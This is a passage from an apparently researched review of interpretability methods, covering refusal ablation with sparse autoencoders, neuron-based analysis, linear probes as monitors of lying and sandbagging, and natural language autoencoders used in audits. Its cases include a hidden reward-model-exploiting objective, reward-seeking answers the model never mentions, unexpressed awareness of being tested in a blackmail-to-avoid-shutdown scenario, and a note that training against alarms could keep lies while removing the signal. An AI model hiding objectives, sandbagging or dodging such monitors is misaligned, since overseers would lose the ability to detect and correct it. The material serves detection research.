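Latents that detect a behavior poorly might still offer a precise way to control it. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested this on refusal in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (July 2026). They ranked an SAE's latents by how closely their directions matched the model's refusal direction, ablated between 50 and 3,200 of the top-ranked latents, and counted how many harmful requests the model then answered. They compared this with steering against the refusal direction itself, which they call dense steering. They call an intervention localized if it changes behavior more for a given amount of disturbance to the activations.

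This comparison can easily be unfair because the dense method changed every layer, while the SAE method changed only one. If both have a total budget of 1 and the dense method spreads it evenly over 40 layers, each layer changes by only 0.025. The SAE method can seem more efficient simply because its whole budget goes to one layer.

On Gemma 2 9B, ablating SAE latents looked more efficient than dense steering at equal total disturbance. Luo and colleagues then applied dense steering only at the SAE's layer. The advantage reversed at every level of disturbance, with latent ablation producing up to 29 percentage points fewer harmful answers. The result was the same when they limited dense steering to directions that the chosen latents could express.

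The SAE method kept a large advantage on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but for those models Luo and colleagues report only the comparison with steering at all layers, so the advantage might also shrink or reverse in a fair test.

They also found that a strong intervention can appear to remove only refusal when it has actually broken the model. An automated judge sometimes labeled garbled text as unsafe, so the team counted an answer as a success only if it was both unsafe and coherent. On the smallest Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, a second judge hardly agreed with the first, and the model's ability to reason collapsed.

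No single latent acted as a switch for refusal. The largest intervention on Gemma 2 9B ablated 3,200 of the dictionary's approximately 16,000 latents. The study doesn't test whether an SAE can find refusal by itself, since the team used the known refusal direction to choose the latents. Dense steering was better for making a model refuse more because it did less harm to the model's other abilities.

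### Latents that matter by being suppressed

Most of these searches began with latents that were active when the behavior occurred. Swain and Dutta (2026) argue in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that this approach can miss the latents that matter most. In five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found latents that contribute to refusal but can be suppressed by other active latents. A jailbreak can therefore work partly by suppressing these latents, without activating anything recognizably harmful.

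The suppressed latent would not appear in a list of active latents or in a standard attribution graph. A tool that measures only activity cannot distinguish it from a latent unrelated to the prompt. Researchers have to ask what would have activated it and what suppressed it.

This is another possible reason the search in the lying game found nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues looked mainly for deception latents that became active, so they would not have noticed if the game had suppressed an honesty latent. Nobody appears to have checked whether it did.

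### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results came from studies in which researchers named a concept and then used the SAE to detect it or steer with it. In the successful studies, researchers did not know which concept they needed and used the SAE to find candidates. An SAE is a poor choice for a known concept because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and because someone who can name the concept can usually train a probe or write a prompt. Probes and prompts can't produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

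They also explain why a latent that misses many cases can still be useful for discovery, even though each miss would be an error in a monitor. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know which qualities of a headline attract readers. The researchers can get the idea of "surprise" from an SAE latent even if it misses half of the surprising headlines. They can then label the headlines themselves and check whether surprise predicts clicks, without using the latent again.

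The argument fits much of the evidence. Smith and colleagues found latents of little use for detecting harmful intent, but they noticed the question marks in their data because of a latent. Wang and colleagues found a toxic persona without setting out to look for one. Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs can never succeed with known concepts, and they cite some recent positive results.

*AuditBench* fits the argument less well. The agent did not know which of many possible behaviors it was looking for, so this was a discovery task. SAEs barely helped. The 50 generic prompts may have been a poor test of the SAE, or the agent may have used it badly. Either explanation would mean that an SAE's usefulness for discovery depends on having suitable prompts, a model to compare with, or a skilled investigator. An auditor who suspects nothing in particular may have none of these.

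Discovery also depends on being able to check hypotheses drawn from the SAE. Question marks and threats are easy to spot in a model's answers, but it is much harder to confirm that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, because its wrong answers may look exactly like those of a weaker model.

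## Would a different unit of analysis find what sparse features miss?

A search through an SAE's latents may fail because latents are the wrong unit of analysis. Some researchers expect better results from other units, such as the model's own neurons or pieces of its weight matrices. Others suspect that some behavior comes from so many small contributions that no choice of units would give a short explanation. The evidence for neurons improved a good deal in late 2026, but most of it concerns behavior much simpler than strategic lying or sandbagging.

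### The case for returning to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they believed that superposition packs unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the classic evidence for this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find that evidence in 2019.

In the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons, for later layers to read back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

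InceptionV1's last layer had also looked hopeless to interpret, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features, and found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions divided them among several neurons. This is not how a network would behave if it ran out of room and packed unrelated things together.

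Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern starts responding to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the texts that activate the neuron after training would probably call it incoherent.

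A neuron in many current models multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$h_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

The neuron then adds $h_j w_j$ to the stream, where $w_j$ is a fixed vector and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since $h_j$ can be positive or negative, the neuron can add or subtract $w_j$, and these two "poles" can have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. In GPT-2, GPT-4's explanations had worked for under 2 percent of neurons. But the two figures use different standards. The GPT-2 figure counts only neurons whose explanations predicted most of the variance in their activity, while the Qwen figure depends on what the auditor counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor considers. Cammarata acknowledges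 both points and asks readers to treat the estimate as a rough guide.

Even if superposition is rare, neurons may not be the right units. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have enough neurons for all its features without aligning each feature with a single neuron. For example, two neurons can represent two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports something like this in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, where principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could fairly reply that AlexNet predates the architectural changes that made the difference.

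### Pruning neurons and describing them

Neurons have a clear advantage over latents because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, so a full list of them leaves no reconstruction error. The network also applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons real steps in the computation. The coordinates of the MLP's output don't have this role, because rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, wouldn't change what the model does.

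Earlier comparisons suggested that circuits for subject-verb agreement need many more neurons than SAE latents, but they treated coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, instead used the neurons inside the MLP and a less noisy way of estimating their effects. They found circuits as sparse and faithful as those made of SAE latents.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Cammarata's picture on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every token, the team kept only the most active neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 percent. If the original loss were 2.0, the increase would be 0.058. If a tenfold increase in training compute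 also lowered the loss by 0.3, the pruned model would match one trained with about 64 percent of the compute. This is mild damage for an intervention at every layer, though an average over ordinary text could hide the loss of a rare behavior.

The team then traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions in three tests:

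- **Detection.** The judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones recovered 73 percent of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that anyone could restore.
- **Synthesis.** Texts written from a description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

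The detection score is less impressive than it looks because strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. Simulation is a better test because the model has to run on the activations the description predicts. But it covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues also find easiest to describe.

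### Labels based on a neuron's output

A description of the texts that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at the vectors that neurons add. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though the difference between the texts makes it look polysemantic. Its automated description doesn't mention the name.

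A neuron whose output vector combined two unrelated concepts would add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This should make concepts easier to follow from layer to layer than with SAEs, which researchers usually train separately for each layer.

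The result on facts matters most for failed searches. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Yet these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A behavior can therefore be spread over many parts and still be understandable if someone examines the parts together.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen without labeled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. For audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the original model with the same neuron in finetuned models that had hidden triggers,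 emergent misalignment, or traits picked up from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors.

SAEs have a similar record. Finetuning on a narrow task tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model, so finding a behavior in such a model is weaker evidence that the same method would find behavior learned during ordinary training.

### How far the neuron results reach

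The pruning results come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group, which publishes under a pseudonym, fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and asked how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Within each family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

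| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The group also points out that the 7.8 percent kept in Goodfire's test excludes an expert that handles every token, which Goodfire did not prune. Including that expert raises the share to about 18 percent, though ranking all the active neurons together lowers it to 12 percent.

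An explanation with 286,000 neurons is too long for anyone to read. But those neurons cover everything the model needs to predict a token, and a single behavior might depend on only a few of them.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, provide the best available estimate of how often that happens. On 10 million prompts they scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by its estimated effect on the likeliest next token $\hat{y}$:

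$$a_j = \left| h_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

They linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together among the top scorers, then used a clustering algorithm to find groups they call communities. A community explained some layers' contribution to a prediction if it passed three tests on a new prompt. Ablating the community had to change the prediction a lot, and so did ablating nearly all of the MLP neurons in those layers. Ablating everything in those layers except the community and a few neurons that are nearly always influential had to change the prediction very little.

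One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Ablating it shifted predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the always-influential neurons, and ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect because they promote the same words, so a search that ablated neurons one at a time would have missed all six.

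Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 percent of new prompts. The share fell to 3.3 percent when the team required them to explain the contributions of at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. The explained behaviors include grammar, fixed phrases, copying from earlier text and some arithmetic. Nothing passed on the other nine in ten prompts, and Shilov and colleagues say this could be due to both the method's limits and computations that really use many neurons. When a search finds nothing, neuron researchers face the same uncertainty as SAE researchers.

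The choice of prompts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, on gibberish, and on jailbreaks, because interpretability was originally meant to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. Neurons have an advantage on scrambled text because they would not turn into error nodes, as a transcoder's missing latents do, but their descriptions might stop being accurate.

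Neurons and learned latents also overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder latents are effectively single neurons. The rest of the transcoder varied with the training seed and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input, but it represented many interpretable concepts that single neurons did not. Discarding it would lose those concepts.

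Readable neurons may still be hard to connect into circuits. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so the direction one neuron writes to will partly overlap with directions that unrelated neurons read from. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls the resulting connections interference weights. Two parts that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which suggests a function that doesn't exist. Turner and colleagues still treat neurons as polysemantic, but their point about weights would hold even for a perfect set of units.

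### Breaking up the weights

Activations alone don't show which variables the later layers use, since that depends on the weights. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for parts in the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Piece $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. In stochastic parameter decomposition, a version from 2025, a small extra network gives every piece an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each input $x$. Training then multiplies the piece by

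$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and the model's output must stay almost the same regardless. A penalty pushes the importances down, so that each input uses as few pieces as possible.

The random strengths make this a stricter test than ablating one piece at a time. If two pieces can replace each other, the random draws will sometimes weaken both at once, the output will get worse, and training will have to raise the importance of at least one. The pieces also add up to the original matrix, apart from a small difference that training reduces.

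Linsefors cites a later version, Goodfire's VPD, which found fewer live pieces in a model's MLPs than the MLPs have neurons. If the MLPs contained many more mechanisms than neurons, VPD should have found more pieces than neurons. But a method that merged or missed rare mechanisms would also find few pieces.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. An SAE needs only stored activations from one layer, while this method has to fit pieces for whole matrices and run the model repeatedly with the pieces at different strengths. It has mostly been applied to small models so far. Someone also has to interpret each piece, as with latents.

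### Training models to be easier to read

Researchers can also train a new model whose parts are simple from the start. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which almost all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. One circuit, small enough for a person to check every connection, closes a Python string with the right quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

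These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. The team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current frontier models have.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits activity instead of connections by letting only the most active neurons in each MLP pass on their values. Its neurons mostly respond to one thing, and they score 0.866 on an automated test of their labels. Greater sparsity increases the loss, but a moderately wider network can make up for this, a more encouraging tradeoff than with sparse weights. Because the model's units are known, researchers can also use it to check whether an SAE would have recovered them.

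Neither approach explains a model that already exists. To use a readable model to explain why a deployed model lied, an overseer would need evidence that both lie for the same reasons. OpenAI's attempts to link a sparse model to an ordinary one were preliminary.

### Behavior that may have no short explanation

Arithmetic best illustrates the case against a compact mechanism. Nikankin and coworkers argued in 2024 that language models add and subtract by combining many rules of thumb. Given 27 + 64, one neuron might respond to a first number in the twenties and promote answers in the eighties and nineties, while another might promote answers ending in 1. Their combined effect favors 91, although no single neuron adds the numbers. If they are right, researchers can list the rules but won't find an addition feature.

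Shilov and colleagues describe a later study, from 2026, in which Feucht and coworkers traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The neurons form groups that repeat with different periods, as one would expect if the model represents numbers on circles. The model also uses them for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The earlier account and this one may both be partly right, since a model can have rules of thumb as well as a shared mechanism, but the earlier analysis alone would have made addition look more scattered than it is.

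Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, make a stronger claim for scattered computation. They studied a model with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, without writing out its reasoning. Probes on those states detected with about 90 percent accuracy whether a partly solved Sudoku broke a rule. But removing the directions the probes used did no more harm than removing random directions.

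Rodrigues and Kang then trained SAEs on the states and compared ablating the 50 most active latents with ablating 50 random ones. On Sudoku, accuracy per cell fell by 3.63 percentage points when they ablated the most active latents and by 3.40 when they ablated the random ones. On mazes, ablating the random latents hurt accuracy slightly more. They also tested a model trained by a method that tracks every intermediate step, which might have encouraged more localized features. It lost 29.64 points when the top latents were ablated and 29.63 when the random ones were. They conclude that the computation is distributed across the states.

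That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. They ranked latents by activity, which is a poor guide to influence, and they list better rankings as future work. They also continued each run from the SAE's decoded output and compared the result with the untouched model, so both conditions discarded the reconstruction error as well as 50 latents. If losing the error caused most of the damage, the choice of latents would hardly matter, and results as close as 29.64 and 29.63 strongly suggest this. Comparing each ablation with the full reconstruction would separate the effect of removing latents from the effect of losing the error.

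Researchers at Transluce did much to show that circuits of neurons can be sparse, yet they hold that such circuits did not explain complex behavior. A circuit can show how a model picks "are" over "is" at one token. But a decision to mislead someone may unfold over hundreds of tokens, and a separate circuit for each token would not obviously explain why the model made that decision.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in 2025 that we should expect such failures, because large networks are complex systems in which behavior can emerge from very many weak interactions and may have no compact mechanism. Their argument doesn't let us predict which behaviors we will fail to explain. Agreement after "an" takes six neurons, for example, while recalling a fact takes many that are still readable. To argue that a particular behavior has no compact mechanism, researchers would want to show that several kinds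 of unit fail on it even when they test parts in combination, though a unit that nobody has tried might still work.

### How to tell whether a unit is right

A faithful and readable explanation of a behavior may not be the only one. A circuit for "A or B, but not both" could check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It could also check for A without B, check for B without A, and accept either. If a network contains both mechanisms, each will reproduce the behavior when everything else is ablated. In 2025, Méloux and coworkers found that, in small networks trained on logical functions, different circuits could reproduce the same behavior and one circuit could have several valid interpretations.

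Researchers can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many small regions of the fish's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the people's emotions. If someone tests 10,000 regions and accepts results that chance would produce one time in a thousand, about ten will pass by luck. A dictionary with millions of latents offers far more opportunities for such false positives.

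Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Heap and coworkers found in 2025 that SAE latents from untrained transformers could be about as readable as those from trained ones. Text has a great deal of structure, and a random network preserves much of it, so a latent can respond to one kind of word even in an untrained model. A readable latent may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model learned in training.

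Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control for any claim about learned structure. Comparing the chosen parts with random directions or random groups of neurons tests instead whether they matter more than others of the same kind. The six neurons for "an" pass this test easily, since ablating six random neurons leaves most predictions nearly unchanged. Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines in their study of neurons. For a fair comparison, changing the random parts should disturb the activations about as much as changing the chosen ones.

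Artificial data provide a third check, because researchers know which features they put in and can count how many an SAE recovers, which they can't do for a real language model. In one such test, SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and stating its uncertainty and the alternatives to it. For the rule about "an", this would mean repeating the search on new samples of text, then reporting how often it finds the same six neurons and whether another group of neurons predicts the effects of new interventions equally well. Researchers could do the same with latents or pieces of the weights, and then compare units by how well they predict the model's behavior instead of how readable they look.

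## Can a monitor catch a behavior that nobody has traced to a feature?

Knowing that something is going wrong may be enough to stop an AI agent before it deletes a database, and a monitor can signal this without splitting the model's activity into latents, neurons or pieces of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

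Tools that read activations have already exposed behavior that nobody had traced to a feature. They rely on something else, such as labeled examples of the behavior, an independent way to check the tool's output, or a set of runs that the overseer already trusts.

### Probes as monitors

A linear probe computes a score from an activation $h$ and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold $\tau$:

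$$w^\top h + b > \tau$$

Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that activations labeled bad score high and the others score low. The model computes $h$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can run on every token. The probe also uses the whole activation, including whatever an SAE would leave in its reconstruction error. That probably helped the plain probe outperform SAE probes at detecting harmful intent.

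Developers can set a probe's false alarm rate using only harmless examples. If they want one alarm per thousand harmless requests, they set the threshold at the score that one in a thousand of those requests exceeds. To measure how many bad cases the probe would catch at that threshold, they need bad examples. Harmful requests are easy to collect, but there are few confirmed cases of a model lying strategically or underperforming on purpose, so researchers make their own by telling or training a model to misbehave, as the blue team in the sandbagging game did. Testing whether a probe trained on staged lies also catches unstaged ones would require a collection of unstaged lies, which the probe was supposed to help find.

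### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe can also score well by reading information that has little to do with how the model produces the behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) examined this for a probe that detects truth in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The model received factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, with an instruction to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

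The team used an SAE to split the probe's score into contributions from latents:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i z_i \,(w^\top d_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The team ranked the latents by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how closely a latent's direction matches the probe's, and separately by the average slope of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to $z_i$. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The probe weights the other 88 latents in its top 100 heavily, but the model's answer is less sensitive to them.

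Ablating 16 of the shared latents changed 13 percent of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27 percent. Ablating latents that only the probe ranked high changed about 6 percent, and ablating random ones changed 1 percent. But the probe's own score shifted by 24 percent when the team ablated the probe-only latents and by 5 percent when they ablated the shared ones.

Part of this gap exists because the team chose the shared latents for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller when the team ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, with 12.2 percent of answers changed versus 8.5 percent. Comparing ways to pick latents from the probe alone is more informative. A latent can point in the probe's direction but contribute nothing because it is rarely active. When the team also took activity into account, the chosen latents changed 17.6 percent of answers, nearly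 three times as many as the latents chosen by direction alone. The result is therefore mainly evidence against inferring causes from a probe's weights. It doesn't show that the truth probe as a whole is irrelevant to the model's answers, and Tiwari and colleagues started from a direction known to influence those answers.

The ablations also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, they changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of whether the statements were true.

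A monitor can catch a behavior using a signal that doesn't cause it, as long as the two keep occurring together. If a probe detects a by-product of lying, for example, a new kind of prompt could produce lies without the by-product. Training the model to avoid alarms could also remove the by-product but leave the lies.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that, unlike a probe, needs no labels and produces text instead of a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The pair works in four steps:

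1. Record an activation $h$ at one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the model, and scale it to length one.
2. Insert it into the first copy, the verbalizer $V$, in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only this text to the second copy, the reconstructor $R$, which has just the layers up to the one where $h$ came from. It outputs a vector of the same size as $h$.
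4. Train both copies to make the vector match the original activation.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(z) \big\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction improved. The team prevented this by first training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary texts, and by penalizing the verbalizer when its wording drifted too far. They then looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes barely affected reconstruction, so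 most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

After training on summaries alone, the autoencoders explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and by the end of training they explained 60 to 80 percent. The remaining 20 to 40 percent is reconstruction error, whose typical length is 45 to 63 percent of an activation's typical distance from the mean. As with an SAE, we can't tell from the percentage whether the missing part matters for a particular behavior. The error is also easier to overlook than in a circuit diagram, which has error nodes, because the verbalizer's fluent paragraph gives no sign of what was left out.

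### Testing whether the text describes causes

The reconstructor makes a causal test possible. A researcher edits the explanation, reconstructs an activation from each version, and adds the difference to the model's real activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{R(z_{\mathrm{edited}}) - R(z)}{\lVert R(z_{\mathrm{edited}}) - R(z) \rVert}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, changed related words to match, and used the edited version to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked cleanly only about half the time. Replacing the activation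 with one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it did work on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The rhyme test is weak because adding a "mouse" vector might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. To avoid this problem, a second test asked Opus for an odd number after telling it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the explanations. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, the original behavior depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

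### What the explanations turned up in audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and did so again when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The explanations had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the hypothesis independently of the explanations. They didn't need to locate a "reply in Russian" feature.

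A harder test used the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, a version of Haiku 3.5. An AI agent had to discover that the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, came from its knowledge of flaws in the systems that score AI answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without the tool succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs surfaced latents for individual habits, including adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

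A success rate of 13 percent can still be useful if an auditor can make many attempts. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 75 percent of the time, but the auditor would have to recognize the right report among as many as nine wrong ones.

This model may also have been unusually easy to interpret. It had learned its objective partly from documents describing that objective, and in *AuditBench* internal tools helped more on models trained that way. The results also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for these flaws. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the explanations described specific habits but not the idea behind them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar behavior would not know which layer to choose.

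### Evaluation awareness that a model does not express

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them as tests. Reading the model's answers reveals this only if the model mentions it. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined in one run without writing anything about a test, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

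Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness by this measure. In 7 of those 10, the model never expressed awareness in its answers. The rate was 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

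These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would count about 5 percent of transcripts as aware, because each transcript has 50 explanations. If awareness appeared at 1 percent of the tokens in every transcript, the rule would catch only about 39 percent of the transcripts. In the blackmail test, the tool found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the remarks took up a small part of a long answer. The figures are therefore suitable for comparing tests but not for estimating how often the model recognizes one.

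Because there is no record of what the model represented to check the explanations against, the team changed things that should raise or lower its awareness of being tested. For example, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone puzzled by a lab result. Measured awareness fell or stayed level on all eleven tests they rewrote this way, but a verbalizer that merely reacted to exam-like wording would give the same result. The team also steered the model toward and away from awareness without changing the prompt, and the measurements moved as expected. But this steering adds a direction computed from prompts about testing, so the verbalizer may partly have been describing what the researchers had added. There is good evidence that the explanations respond to something related to evaluation in the activations, but weaker evidence that it affects the model's conduct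 in a given transcript.

### Invented detail

The explanations contain many false statements. The one for the couplet included a line that wasn't in the prompt, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer". Another, for a text on Korean history, referred to a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

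The training loss may explain why such errors persist. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still directs the reconstructor toward Korean history, which helps reconstruction more than writing nothing. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those on a related subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. These averages were noisy, so reconstruction is a poor test of any single sentence.

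Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims are more likely to be true when they recur at neighboring tokens. They established this for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. An overseer cares about claims about what the model was computing, and it is only a reasonable guess that the same rules hold for those.

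In the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers had the model use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph then showed that Opus had worked out an answer ending in 91 before calling the tool and had relied on that more than on the tool's output. An overseer who had only the explanations could have reported that the model was being deceptive.

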